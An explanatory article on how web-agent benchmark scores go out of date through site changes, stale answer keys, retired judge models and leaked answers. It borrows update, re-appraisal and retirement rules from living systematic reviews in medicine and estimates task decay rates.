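# Keeping web-agent benchmarks valid as websites, answers and leaks change

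## What a web agent's score depends on and how it goes out of date

A web agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by searching, reading and operating websites over many steps. For example, if someone asks it to book a table or compare insurance quotes, it opens pages, fills in forms and clicks buttons until it stops and reports back. Researchers measure web agents with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks. An agent's score is usually the share of tasks it completes.

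A web agent's score depends on many things besides the agent, and most of them keep changing after the benchmark's release. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, describe a score as the output of a pipeline in which every stage can go wrong. They re-examined 150 public runs that five web and desktop benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, either because the agent had done the task or because the task was impossible. The audit covers only recorded failures, so it doesn't estimate how often agents receive passes they didn't earn.

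### The parts of a test

For example, a benchmark might ask an agent to shop at Northfell, an imaginary online shop for outdoor gear. The agent must find the cheapest two-person tent under 2 kg that is in stock, put it in the basket, and report its name and price.

That instruction is the task. The environment is the websites, search tools and accounts the agent works with, which here are Northfell's pages, the search engine that leads to them and the customer account. The ground truth is the answer or end state that the benchmark counts as correct, here a tent called the Lark 2, at $189, in the basket. The checker is the program, AI model or person that decides whether the run passed. A short program would be enough for the tent, since it only has to compare the name and price and confirm that the tent is in the basket. When correct answers are harder to specify, many benchmarks use an AI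 model, known as a judge model, to decide from the agent's screenshots and final message whether the agent succeeded.

A web agent's score depends on both the language model that chooses its actions and the software that feeds the model pages, carries out its clicks and limits how long it may try. Naming only the model therefore leaves out a good part of what produced the score. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna in four such programs for *EverydayBench*. It passed 32.47% of tasks in Codex, 22.08% in Goose, 20.78% in Pi and 12.99% in Qwen Code. The Codex run also used a higher reasoning setting, so the software does not explain the whole range, but the other three runs shared a setting and still differed by up to nine points.

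The date of the run also affects a score, by an amount that depends on the environment. A live benchmark runs on real websites as they are on the day of the test, while a frozen benchmark runs on archived, self-hosted or generated pages that stay the same between tests. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) is a frozen benchmark that uses saved snapshots of pages from 137 real websites. Its 2,350 tasks ask models to predict the next step of a recorded human demonstration. A month later, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023)
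 built working sites for *WebArena*, including a shop and a forum, with 812 tasks and a script that resets everything to the same starting state. They avoided live sites because bot checks and unpredictable content changes would spoil comparisons over time. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a live benchmark with 643 tasks on 15 sites such as Amazon and Booking. Its researchers could give only 22.3% of those tasks a full list of correct answers, and they considered even these stable only in the short term.

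### One task, four kinds of change

An agent that passes the tent task in January can score differently later, even if nobody changes the agent, because the environment, the ground truth, the checker or how exposed the answers are may have changed.

**Environment.** In March Northfell redesigns its site. The weight filter moves into a collapsed menu, and the agent, which works from screenshots, never opens it. The January and March results no longer measure the same thing, even if it is fair to call this a real weakness of the agent. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) isolated the effect of redesign by changing the page designs of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop while keeping the tasks and data fixed. Each site had six designs from different eras of the web. Agents that worked from images were vulnerable to the design changes. A redesign can also help an agent. The oldest designs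 had simpler underlying code, which often makes them easier for agents that read text.

In April Northfell adds a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and the tent task becomes a broken task, one that no agent can pass as shipped. A change of search engine can also break a task, even if the site itself stays the same. In one run that Dong and colleagues audited, an agent looking for a place to eat met an error page at DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA at Google, and the benchmark recorded an ordinary failure. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, list other obstacles, including login walls, discontinued products and sold-out dates. They grade the agent's conduct separately from the result, so an agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall keeps its credit for the search, even though the user gets nothing. A single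 success rate doesn't separate the two. Changes in the environment therefore mostly lower a score, and broken tasks always do if the agent could have passed them before.

Even without a CAPTCHA, an agent can fail a task because the **ground truth**, or answer key, is out of date. In May Northfell raises the price of the Lark 2 to $215, and a tent called the Heron, at $199, becomes the cheapest. The agent reads the page, puts the Heron in the basket and reports the right price, but the checker fails it because the answer key still lists the Lark 2. If the checker looked only at the reported answer, it would also pass an agent that skipped the shop and repeated the old price from memory. Among 100 public tasks from a live-site benchmark, *WebFovea* (2026) counted 13 whose reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition, such as global warming potential over 100 years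 instead of 20. A mismatched definition may have been there from the start, but it affects scores in the same way as an outdated answer.

Scores can go out of date even when a benchmark has no answer key. Huang and colleagues set conditions that an answer must meet, then check the agent's claims against the pages it cites, as those pages stand on the day of judging. To test the effect of timing, they saved one set of runs and judged it three times. The mean score was 68.98% at first, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. The agents' outputs were identical each time, so changes to the web account for the drop. When the researchers ran three agents again after 30 days and judged the new runs promptly, they saw no systematic decline.

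**Exposure of answers.** In July someone posts the tent task, with its answer, in a public code repository. An agent that searches for the task's wording may find the answer (search-time contamination), and a model trained later may have memorized it. The score goes up without the agent getting any better at shopping. The leaked answer is wrong by now, but the checker still accepts it because it matches the stale answer key.

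**Checker.** Companies that sell access to AI models regularly withdraw old ones, so a benchmark can lose its judge model whether or not its maintainers want to replace it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the preview version of GPT-4V that WebVoyager relied on was shut down in December 2024. OpenAI listed October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for both o4-mini and the GPT-4 version that WebArena used to compare free-form answers. Its newer list gives January 14, 2027 for GPT-4o.

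Those last two models both served as judges for Online-Mind2Web, a live benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 sites, so their results can show the effect of changing the judge. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) had people and both models assess the same runs by six agents. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Agent | Human graders | GPT-4o as judge | o4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
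| Operator | 61.3 | 71.8 | 58.3 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3 | 59.7 | 47.3 |
| SeeAct | 30.7 | 39.8 | 30.0 |
| Browser Use | 30.0 | 40.1 | 26.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0 | 35.8 | 24.0 |
| Agent-E | 28.0 | 34.7 | 27.0 |

GPT-4o scored every agent higher than the human graders did, and o4-mini scored every agent lower. Replacing one with the other would change Operator's score by 13.5 points and reverse the ranking of SeeAct and Browser Use. Changing the checker can therefore raise or lower scores, and by different amounts for different agents.

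Rewording the judge's instructions can matter as much as changing the judge model. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) used stored runs by two agents on 300 tasks and asked the judge either whether the task probably succeeded or whether the record supports that it did. With one judge, switching from the first question to the second shrank the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent's lead over the Qwen2.5-VL-72B agent from 8.33 points to 1.33. The lead shrank in all five set-ups, though in two of them the reduction could be due to chance.

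### How the changes combine

Because some of these changes raise a score and others lower it, a steady score is weak evidence that a benchmark is sound. Suppose an agent can do 120 of 200 tasks, or 60%. Over a year, 20 tasks break. If they are spread evenly, the agent loses 12 passes and its score drops to 54%. Meanwhile, the answers to ten tasks it used to fail leak out, and its score rises to 59%. The score is only one point lower than at the start, but 22 of the 200 results no longer reflect what the agent can do.

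More generally, let *s* be the agent's success rate on working tasks, *b* the share of tasks that are broken, and *l* the share of all tasks that it passes only because of a leak. With an accurate checker and breakage that falls evenly, the reported score is

*s*(1 − *b*) + *l*.

If a tenth of the tasks are broken and there are no leaks, even a perfect agent can score only 90%, which could easily be mistaken for a limit of the technology. Broken tasks also lower strong agents' scores more than weak agents' scores. An agent that would have scored 90% loses nine points and one that would have scored 30% loses three, so the gap between them narrows even though neither agent has changed.

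Real breakage is rarely so even. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark, even though people had reviewed the tasks carefully before release. Repairs raised accuracy by over 10 percentage points, but unevenly, and the two weakest of the 19 agents tested scored lower than before. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and making a hard task solvable does little for an agent that rarely solves hard tasks. These figures shouldn't be applied to web benchmarks, but the effects are probably uneven there too.

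### Validity and repeatability

A score is valid when it supports the conclusion someone draws from it, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and not for another. When Huang and colleagues ran their three agents again after 30 days, the ranking by average score did not change, which is reassuring for a buyer who only wants the best of the three. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the ranking also held, but the better agent lost most of its lead. A buyer deciding whether that agent is worth twice the price needs to know the size of the lead.

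Repeatability means only that the same agent, tested again in the same way, gets about the same score. It is easier to demonstrate than validity and easy to mistake for it. A checker that wrongly rejects a good answer will reject it every time, so a repeatable score can still be wrong. For example, Dong and colleagues found that WebArena scored an agent's answer as a failure even though the agent had correctly picked out the book recommendations among a forum's top posts.

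Realism and reproducibility also conflict in the choice of environment. A frozen 2023 copy of Northfell would give the same result in 2030, but real shops may look nothing like it by then. The live Northfell stays realistic, but nobody can repeat January's test on it in June. *WebForge* (2026) adds scale as a third requirement and argues that no existing benchmark combines all three.

Comparisons across the two kinds of environment are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) reports that five models scored between 12.8 and 33.1 points lower on an offline version of WebVoyager than their developers had reported on the live one. Some of the live scores may have been inflated, but the offline version also inspects the site's database, for instance to see whether the basket really contains anything. Because both the environment and the checker changed, we can't tell from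 the totals alone how much each contributed to the drop.

### Why the problem is pressing

People read benchmark scores as trends. Princeton's leaderboard page for *Online Mind2Web* plots accuracy against each model's release date, although the tasks run on live sites. Unless all the runs took place at about the same time, the curve reflects changes in the websites as well as improvements in the models. The maintainers have also paused adding new models, and the newest entry is GPT-5 from August 2025. A reader who checks the page in December 2026 finds a best score of 42.33%, from a model more than a year old.

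WebVoyager scores can make agents look more capable than they are. Developers reported success rates close to 90% on it, while the best agent that Xue and colleagues tested on their own benchmark reached 61%. They attribute part of the difference to a lenient judge and part to easy tasks. A simple program that ran one Google search and opened a result solved 51% of a WebVoyager sample. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators did not actively maintain it, so its users patched it themselves. Browser Use's developers dropped 55 tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult. Skyvern's developers changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe into one for at least 4.5 stars. As a result, scores published as WebVoyager results came from different versions of the test. Rules for changing the benchmark, fixed in advance, would have left less room for this. Medicine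 already uses such rules in living systematic reviews, which researchers update continually as new evidence appears.

Some developers also use scores to make decisions about risk, tying safeguards to a model's test results. The direction of an error then matters as much as its size. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once an agent completes 60% of the tasks on a benchmark, and a tenth of those tasks have broken without anyone noticing. An agent that could complete 65% of the tasks if they all worked will score 58.5%, and the safeguards will not come into force. Leaked answers would instead inflate the score and could trigger the safeguards too early, which is wasteful but less dangerous.

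## How living evidence reviews decide when to update, re-appraise and retire

A systematic review is a study of other studies. Reviewers set a question in advance, such as whether blood thinners help people with cancer live longer. They then search for every study that addresses it, judge how much to trust each one and summarize the findings. If they combine the numbers into a single estimate, that calculation is called a meta-analysis. Doctors and the committees that write treatment guidelines rely on these reviews because individual studies are often small and often disagree.

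A review starts to go out of date as soon as its authors stop searching for studies. New trials come out, journals retract old ones, and researchers find better ways to judge a study's quality. Cochrane, an international organization that publishes reviews of health research, originally meant to keep its whole library current. In its guidance on living systematic reviews, Cochrane (2019) concedes that this "has proven impossible in practice". It now uses living reviews for a small set of pressing questions. Their authors keep searching after publication and update the reviews under rules written beforehand.

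### How quickly reviews go out of date

In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) checked 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005 for signals that newer evidence had overtaken them. A numerical signal occurred when a main result, or any result on deaths, gained or lost statistical significance, or when the size of the effect changed by at least half. Other signals were qualitative, such as a new warning about harm in a later guideline, textbook or "pivotal" trial. A pivotal trial was one at least three times as large as the previous largest, or one published in any of five leading medical journals.

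Of the 100 reviews, 57 had a signal. The median time to a signal was 5.5 years, but 23% of the reviews were out of date within two years of publication, 15% within one, and 7% by publication. Some of this aging happened before publication, since only 4% had a signal within a year of their last search. The search date is therefore a better guide than the publication date to how current a review is.

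Reviews also went out of date at different rates. Cardiovascular reviews showed signs of needing an update at 2.7 times the rate of the others, and those whose included studies had conflicting results did so at about twice the rate. A single expiry date would be too late for some reviews and too early for others. The researchers judged the need for updating without specialists in each field, who might have dated some of the signs differently.

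### Rules written in advance

Cochrane calls a review living only if its authors commit in advance to how often they will search and what will make them publish a new version. It advises starting one only if decision makers need the answer, the existing evidence leaves it uncertain, and studies likely to change the conclusion are on the way. The team must also have enough people to keep the review going. Millard, Synnot and colleagues evaluated six pilot projects in *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews* (2019) and found that the authors' work on a review took between five minutes and 32 hours a month.

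Covid-19 met the conditions easily. In *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023) describe their own review of what share of infected people never develop symptoms and how much these people contribute to the spread of the virus. On April 1, 2020, four weeks before their first results, they published a protocol, which sets out a review's question and methods. For a living review, it also covers the search schedule, the update triggers and the reasons for stopping. Fixing these early makes it harder for authors to choose rules that suit their results. The protocol can change, but Heron and colleagues advise authors to record and justify each change before they start the next update.

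Cochrane asks for monthly searches of the main databases and trial registers, but practice is looser. *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)* (Akl, Khabsa and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 76 living reviews in which only 33 reported a fixed interval for updates, with a median of three months. Some recent teams search even less often. The protocol *Comparative effects of treatments for geographic atrophy secondary to age-related macular degeneration* provides for an update every six months, with the last search no more than three months before publication.

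A living review's update trigger determines when newly found studies lead to a new published version. Cochrane offers two kinds of trigger. Authors can update whenever new evidence is likely to change the conclusions, or on fixed dates, which suits topics with a steady stream of studies. In *Interventions for myopia control in children*, Lawrenson, Shah and colleagues (2023) chose to wait until new evidence changes a finding or their confidence in it. Teams can also combine fixed dates with event triggers. *Efficacy, safety and policy implications of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer’s disease*, a protocol, specifies searches every six months and unscheduled updates after a major regulatory approval or a pivotal trial. Teams still have to judge how large a change should count, since Cochrane notes that there are no established numerical thresholds.

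The choice of trigger affects how often a review is republished. In the pilots that Millard and colleagues evaluated, the team reviewing fruit and vegetable consumption in children followed a four-month schedule and republished twice. No other team formally republished during the evaluation, although one found 96 new studies. The team reviewing blood thinners for people with cancer found five new studies, but it was waiting for evidence that would change its conclusions and found none.

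Readers can't tell a review whose update trigger has not been met from an abandoned one. Cochrane therefore has editors post a dated notice after every monthly search. If the search found nothing, the editors give its date and confirm that the conclusions are up to date. If it found a study that is unlikely to matter, they count the study as pending. The authors need the editors' approval for this decision. If the study is likely to matter, the notice gives the month in which readers can expect the new version. Editors move old notices to a history section instead of overwriting them.

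### Versions and new protocols

Akl and colleagues drew up a checklist of what living reviews should report. Review authors should number each version, cite the previous one and explain what prompted the new one. They should also list any changes to methods and results from the previous version, or state that there were none, so that returning readers don't have to reread the whole review. The review of infections without symptoms went through six versions.

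| Version | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 29, 2020 | Preprint |
| 2 | May 24, 2020 | Preprint |
| 3 | July 28, 2020 | Preprint |
| 4 | September 22, 2020 | Journal article |
| 5 | January 30, 2022 | Preprint |
| 6 | May 26, 2022 | Journal article |

Three versions came out in three months, but then 16 months passed between the fourth and the fifth. The volume of research explains much of the delay. The first search, in March 2020, returned 89 records to screen, and the search in February 2021 returned 4,213. The core team of seven could not keep up and recruited 20 volunteers. When version 6 appeared, the latest search that Heron and colleagues list was more than ten months old. Cochrane's standards for updates allow a search to be at most 12 months old and recommend six.

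Other teams updated their reviews less reliably, so good rules evidently don't guarantee maintenance. Heron and colleagues found 97 self-described living reviews of Covid-19, of which only 34 had ever been updated. Some were too new to need an update, but of the 22 first published in the first half of 2021, only seven had one by November 2022.

A review can change so much that a new version number is misleading. Cochrane's standards require a new protocol if authors make important changes to the question or the general method. Cumpston and Flemyng (2024), in *Updating a review*, add that it is sometimes better to treat the work as a new review. Their example is a review of all treatments for shoulder pain, which grew so large that Cochrane split it by type of treatment and later split the physiotherapy part again. Since April 1, 2025, authors who propose an update have also had to work through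 a Cochrane decision framework, which covers, among other things, whether the treatment is still in use and whether new kinds of study call for a new protocol.

Narrowing a review's question is easier than widening it. When Heron's team dropped small studies of single families after their third version, their old searches still covered everything they needed. Adding a topic would have meant searching the earlier literature again.

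### Judging old studies again

Authors may reopen a review because of new evidence or because the standard tool for rating each study's risk of bias has changed. Risk of bias is the chance that flaws in how researchers designed or ran a study distorted its result. Ratings from an old tool and a new one don't mix well, so Cochrane's standards require authors to assess all studies consistently, including those from earlier versions of the review. Switching to the newer tool, Risk of Bias 2, is optional. Authors should first consider how many trials they have already rated, how many new ones they expect, how well they applied the old tool and whether they can manage the work.

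Such a change can weaken a conclusion even if no new patient has entered a trial. Reviewers often rate their overall confidence in a body of evidence with a system called GRADE, which covers factors such as risk of bias, imprecision and conflict between results. If reviewers find flaws in the main studies with the new tool, the GRADE rating can drop even though the estimated effect is unchanged.

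Akl and colleagues ask authors to report whether they applied a change of method to the studies they had already included. The team reviewing infections without symptoms made such a change when it developed a new tool for assessing bias after its third version, because the kinds of study it included had changed. Akl and colleagues illustrate nearly every item on their checklist with a passage from a published review, but they found no example for this one. Teams may well be rating old studies again without reporting it. Without that information, readers who compare two versions can't tell whether the evidence changed or the method of assessing it did.

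Reviewers may also need to re-appraise a study when new information about it appears. One review of hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19, quoted by Akl and colleagues, had relied on three preprints. When the final papers came out, the reviewers re-appraised the studies and raised one's risk-of-bias rating from moderate to serious.

Cumpston and Flemyng tell reviewers to check every included study for corrections and retractions and to find out the reasons for them. If the data appear to be wrong or fabricated, reviewers should remove them from the analysis, report that they did so, and check other eligible studies by the same researchers. For the second version of a review of drugs to prevent Covid-19, the team excluded a retracted trial that had found large benefits from ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug. In another review that Akl and colleagues quote, neither the findings nor the certainty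 ratings changed after the reviewers added new studies and dropped a retracted one.

### When to stop

Murad, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Proposed triggers for retiring a living systematic review*, argue that nobody can update a review indefinitely and propose triggers for stopping:

- The evidence has become conclusive for the outcomes that decision makers need. The researchers would judge this mainly by the GRADE rating, since statistical tests alone capture too little.
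- The question has become less important to the people who use the answer, including patients, clinicians and policymakers.
- Nobody expects new studies on the topic.
- The money or staff for further updates has run out.

They applied the proposal to their own review of a class of drugs for high-risk kidney cancer, which they retired after a last update.

Most of these triggers are the reverse of the conditions for starting a living review. Running out of money is different, because a review can lose its funding when its conclusions are least certain, so readers need to know why the team stopped. Cochrane asks for a final update and an abstract that states how long the review was living and why that ended. The review then stays in the library as an ordinary review, and a team may still update it later. When Cochrane wrote this guidance in 2019, none of its living reviews had gone through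 the process. Heron and colleagues examined 97 reviews and found no clear statement that any had ended, though most had never been updated.

### The problem of repeated looks

Testing for an effect at every update also raises the chance that a useless treatment will look effective. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. That 5% applies to a single test. If the data come in equal batches and authors test all the data so far after each one, the chance of at least one false positive is about 8% after two tests, 14% after five and 19% after ten, and it keeps rising. It would be 40% after ten fully separate tests, but it is lower here because each test reuses the earlier data.

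Sequential methods correct for repeated testing, typically by setting a stricter threshold for each analysis. Cochrane tells review teams not to use them for the main analyses in living reviews. Cumpston and Flemyng make an exception for a series of studies that researchers planned together from the start. The policy makes sense if readers consider the size of an effect and the certainty of the evidence, because then it matters little when a result first becomes statistically significant.

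That defense is weaker for a benchmark with a safety threshold, where crossing the line is what matters. Suppose the developer that promised extra safeguards at a score of 60% tests an agent every month on 200 freshly drawn tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 55% has about a 9% chance of reaching the threshold in any one month, and about a two in three chance of reaching it at least once in a year. The developer would then add the safeguards too early. Lifting the safeguards after a single score below 60% would be more dangerous, because an agent with a true success rate of 65% has a roughly even chance of scoring that low at least once in a year.

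### What the rules would mean for a benchmark

Cochrane and the other groups above wrote their rules for health research and do not address AI benchmarks. The middle column of this table is therefore an inference from medical practice, and the last column is a judgment of how well each rule carries over.

| Rule for a living review | Counterpart for a benchmark | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Start only if decisions depend on an unsettled answer and new evidence is coming | Maintain the benchmark continually only if people act on its scores and new agents could change the picture | Good |
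| Publish a protocol first | Publish the checking schedule, update triggers and stopping rules before the first scores | Good |
| Search at fixed intervals | Check the websites, answer keys, checker and possible leaks on fixed dates | Good, though the intervals may need to be shorter |
| Update when conclusions are likely to change | Issue a new version when faults could change a ranking or move a score across a threshold | Good, but maintainers must choose the numbers themselves |
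| Post a dated status notice | Show the date of the last check and the number of known faulty tasks beside the scores | Good for totals, risky for details of tasks |
| Number each version and list the changes | Attach a version number to every score and record each change | Good for the number, risky for a full public list |
| Write a new protocol if the question changes | Give the benchmark a new name if it starts to test a different ability | Good |
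| Rate old studies again with a new bias tool | Grade stored runs again with a new checker | Good if the maintainers kept the runs |
| Take out retracted studies and recalculate | Take out broken or leaked tasks and recalculate earlier scores | Good if results exist for each task |
| Retire the review when the evidence is conclusive | Retire the benchmark when it no longer separates agents | Poor: the reason for stopping is different |
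| Make no correction for repeated looks | Fix the number of test runs in advance, or correct for them, if a score triggers action | Poor: the medical rule doesn't suit thresholds |

### Where the comparison fails

Publishing a benchmark's tasks and answers helps to spoil it, whereas publishing a review of a drug doesn't change how well the drug works. The openness that makes a living review trustworthy can therefore damage a benchmark. For example, a public change log that corrects the cheapest tent at Northfell from the Lark 2 to the Heron also reveals the new answer. Maintainers can still publish their rules, dates and totals, but they may have to show the details of individual tasks only to an outside auditor.

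Reviewers also usually assume that a fairly stable effect exists and that each new study brings them closer to it. Benchmark results don't accumulate in this way, because a thousand runs of last year's agent give a precise score for that agent but little information about its successor. The evidence on what web agents can do therefore never becomes conclusive. Medical reviews can have a milder version of this problem. Heron's team expected the studies in their review to converge, but the differences between them grew with each update, and in versions 5 and 6 the team no longer gave a single summary figure for infections without symptoms. The pace of change also differs. The median review in the study by Shojania and colleagues lasted 5.5 years, whereas Huang and colleagues saw the average score of one unchanged set of web-agent runs drop by more than seven points in 30 days. These figures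 measure different things, but using medicine's update intervals for benchmarks would be rash.

Re-appraisal requires access to the old evidence. A reviewer with a new bias tool can reread a trial report from 1995 without repeating the trial. Similarly, benchmark maintainers who change a checker can rescore earlier runs if they kept the screenshots, actions and final answers. But if they change the task itself, they have to run the agents again. If Northfell's tent task becomes a task about sleeping bags, no stored run shows how an older agent would have handled it, and the company that sold access to that agent's model may have withdrawn it. Some old scores can then never be updated, so maintainers who plan to change tasks need to run the old agents on the new version while they still can.

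## Measuring how much of a benchmark has gone out of date

Most rules for updating a benchmark depend on knowing how many of its tasks still work. Maintainers can find out by retrying a sample of the tasks on today's websites, which doesn't require an agent. They can also reread runs that the benchmark marked as failures and look for ones where the agent was not at fault. That takes more work per case, but it also catches the checker's mistakes.

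### Trying the tasks again

In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) tried 780 tasks from Mind2Web, the frozen benchmark of recorded tasks, on the live sites about a year after Mind2Web's release. Of these, 96 (12.3%) had expired because the sites' content or functions had changed. They dropped another 142 because the instructions were ambiguous or because they couldn't determine which steps a successful run must include. Those 142 shouldn't count as decay, since most were probably unclear from the start.

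The 12.3% is probably too low for Mind2Web as a whole, because Pan and colleagues had left out all tasks with time-sensitive descriptions. These include tasks that name a date, such as booking a flight, which can't be done once the date has passed. On the live benchmark WebVoyager, *Back to Basics* (2026) had to move the dates in 64 booking and flight tasks forward by three years to keep them usable. A smaller error makes the figure too high for a single year, because the year is counted from Mind2Web's release but the tasks were recorded earlier and had longer to expire.

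People who re-check tasks can also make mistakes. *Back to Basics* removed 107 WebVoyager tasks as impossible, blocked or outdated, but in one full run a judge model passed an agent on 17 of them. Either those tasks still worked or the judge was wrong, so tasks marked as broken are worth rechecking if an agent is recorded as passing them.

### Turning one check into a forecast

The simplest forecast assumes a constant hazard, which means that every working task is equally likely to break in any given month. If a share *S* of tasks survives for *t* years, the yearly hazard is −ln(*S*)/*t*. For the Mind2Web sample, it is

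−ln(1 − 0.123) = 0.131.

At that rate, half the tasks would be gone after ln(2)/0.131, or about 5.3 years. Sampling error from the choice of the 780 tasks could alone put this figure anywhere from about 4.3 to 6.5 years. But the losses cause problems long before half the tasks are gone. A 300-task benchmark would lose about 19 tasks in the first six months and a tenth of them in just under ten months.

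Other checks on Mind2Web and the benchmarks derived from it imply quite different hazards.

| Check | Tasks | What counted as decay | Period | Share | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, first check | 780 | Task expired | About 1 year | 12.3% | 0.13 |
| Pan and colleagues, follow-up | 542 | Task expired | 3 months | 1.3% | 0.05 |
| Pan and colleagues, follow-up | 542 | Task expired or recorded steps changed | 3 months | 3.3% | 0.14 |
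| Xue and colleagues | 650 | Task invalid or recorded steps outdated | Under 2 years | 47% | Over 0.3 |
| *Online Mind2Web* log | 300 | Maintainers replaced the task | 7 months | 12% | 0.22 |

Much of the spread comes from how decay is defined. In the follow-up, Pan and colleagues found that seven of the 542 tasks they had kept had expired, and that the recorded steps for another 11 no longer matched the site. Counting those 11 nearly triples the hazard. Whether to count them depends on the checker. When the imaginary shop Northfell moved its weight filter, any recording that used the old filter went out of date, but a person could still buy the tent. The move would affect a checker that compares an agent's steps with the recording, but not one that looks in the basket.

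The 47% that Xue and colleagues report covers both kinds of change and comes from a random sample of the original dataset. *WebForge* cites their result as nearly half of the tasks outdated within two years, and elsewhere cites the 12% that expired within one. The two figures shouldn't go on the same curve, because the wider definition behind the 47% could explain much of the difference. Plotted together, they would suggest that decay accelerates, since a constant hazard of 0.131 per year would give only 23% after two years.

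Replacement logs can also be inaccurate, because they can miss broken tasks and include tasks that were already broken at release. The page for *Online Mind2Web* lists 36 tasks that its maintainers replaced on November 3, 2025, seven months after release, and ten more over the next two months. The maintainers relied on reports from users, so they may have missed broken tasks that nobody reported. They also replaced tasks on sites with CAPTCHAs, but some of those CAPTCHAs may have been there from the beginning. The last entry is dated January 2, 2026. If tasks kept breaking after that at a yearly hazard between 0.13 and 0.21, another 34 to 53 of the 300 would have broken by December 2026.

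### Sites fail together

A constant hazard is also doubtful because tasks share websites. When Cambridge Dictionary's bot check blocked the agents in *Back to Basics*, it disabled 43 WebVoyager tasks at once. In two full runs, 93% of attempts on that site ended with the agent reporting a bot check, compared with at most 2.4% on any of the other 14 sites.

When tasks on the same site tend to break together, the average loss hardly changes, but the actual loss is much harder to predict. Suppose WebVoyager's 643 tasks were spread evenly over its 15 sites and the hazard were 0.131 a year. The expected loss in six months would be about 41 tasks. If tasks broke independently, the loss would nearly always be between 29 and 53. If whole sites failed together, there would be a 37% chance of losing no tasks, a 38% chance of losing one site (43 tasks), and a 25% chance of losing two or more sites (at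 least 86 tasks). A maintainer who sees no losses for six months therefore can't conclude that the benchmark is durable.

Tasks on some sites also need replacing more often than tasks on others. Online-Mind2Web's maintainers replaced six tasks in April 2025, and three of those needed replacing again by November. If every task had the same 12% chance of needing replacement over that period, three or more of the six would need it less than 3% of the time. The maintainers try to keep each new task on the same website as the old one, which makes versions easier to compare but leaves the new task exposed to the same site's problems.

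Whether a site is broken can depend on who is testing, so one laboratory's list of broken tasks may be wrong for another. *RMSWeb* (2026) dropped 55 WebVoyager tasks as outdated beyond repair but kept the 43 on Cambridge Dictionary. That site's defenses had reacted to a setting for how the test browser identified itself, so *RMSWeb* ran those tasks separately without it. *WebFovea* could not reach 16 of 100 sites from its author's network.

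A re-check should sample across all the sites and count lost sites as well as lost tasks. *Back to Basics* excluded an Online-Mind2Web site if at least half the attempts on it ended at a bot check or a similar barrier. This removed nine sites and their 20 tasks. On the remaining sites, only five of 560 attempts met a barrier. The rule is easy to apply, but the researchers excluded some sites on little evidence. For example, they removed the science news site phys.org after one of two attempts was blocked.

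### Auditing failed runs

To find out whether a checker rejects good answers, somebody has to compare what agents did with the checker's verdicts. Trying the task by hand doesn't reveal this. Dong and colleagues' audit of 150 failed runs shows how to make the comparison and how uncertain the results can be.

They used public runs with full records of the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots. To keep one agent or type of task from dominating, they sorted the runs into groups, shuffled each group and drew from the groups in turn. This gave them 158 runs, eight of which they used only to test their labeling instructions.

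Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, separately labeled each of the 150 runs as a genuine failure, a success that the checker wrongly rejected, a broken task, or unclear. Two groups of people then labeled 104 of the runs using the same choices, without seeing the models' answers. These were the 74 runs where the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, plus 30 where they agreed. The human labels were final for these runs, with a majority vote where the two groups differed. The other 46 runs kept the label that both models had given them.

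| Benchmark | Setting | Failures audited | Wrongly rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Desktop software | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Rebuilt websites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | Rebuilt websites, visual tasks | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | Questions about the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
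| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Broken tasks were concentrated in AssistantBench, where agents ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that didn't work. On the rebuilt websites of WebArena and VisualWebArena, none of the 46 failures came from a broken task, but the checkers rejected eight good results.

The samples are small, so these rates are uncertain. For all five benchmarks together, the 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in which runs were drawn, is 10.4% to 22.0% for wrong verdicts. Wrongly rejected successes made up 10.7% of the sample (interval 6.7% to 16.6%), and broken tasks made up 4.7% (2.3% to 9.3%). The intervals are wider for single benchmarks. Five of AssistantBench's 23 failures were broken tasks, and the same method gives a range of about 10% to 42% for the true share. WorkArena had no broken tasks among 24 failures, but its true rate could still be up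 to about 14%.

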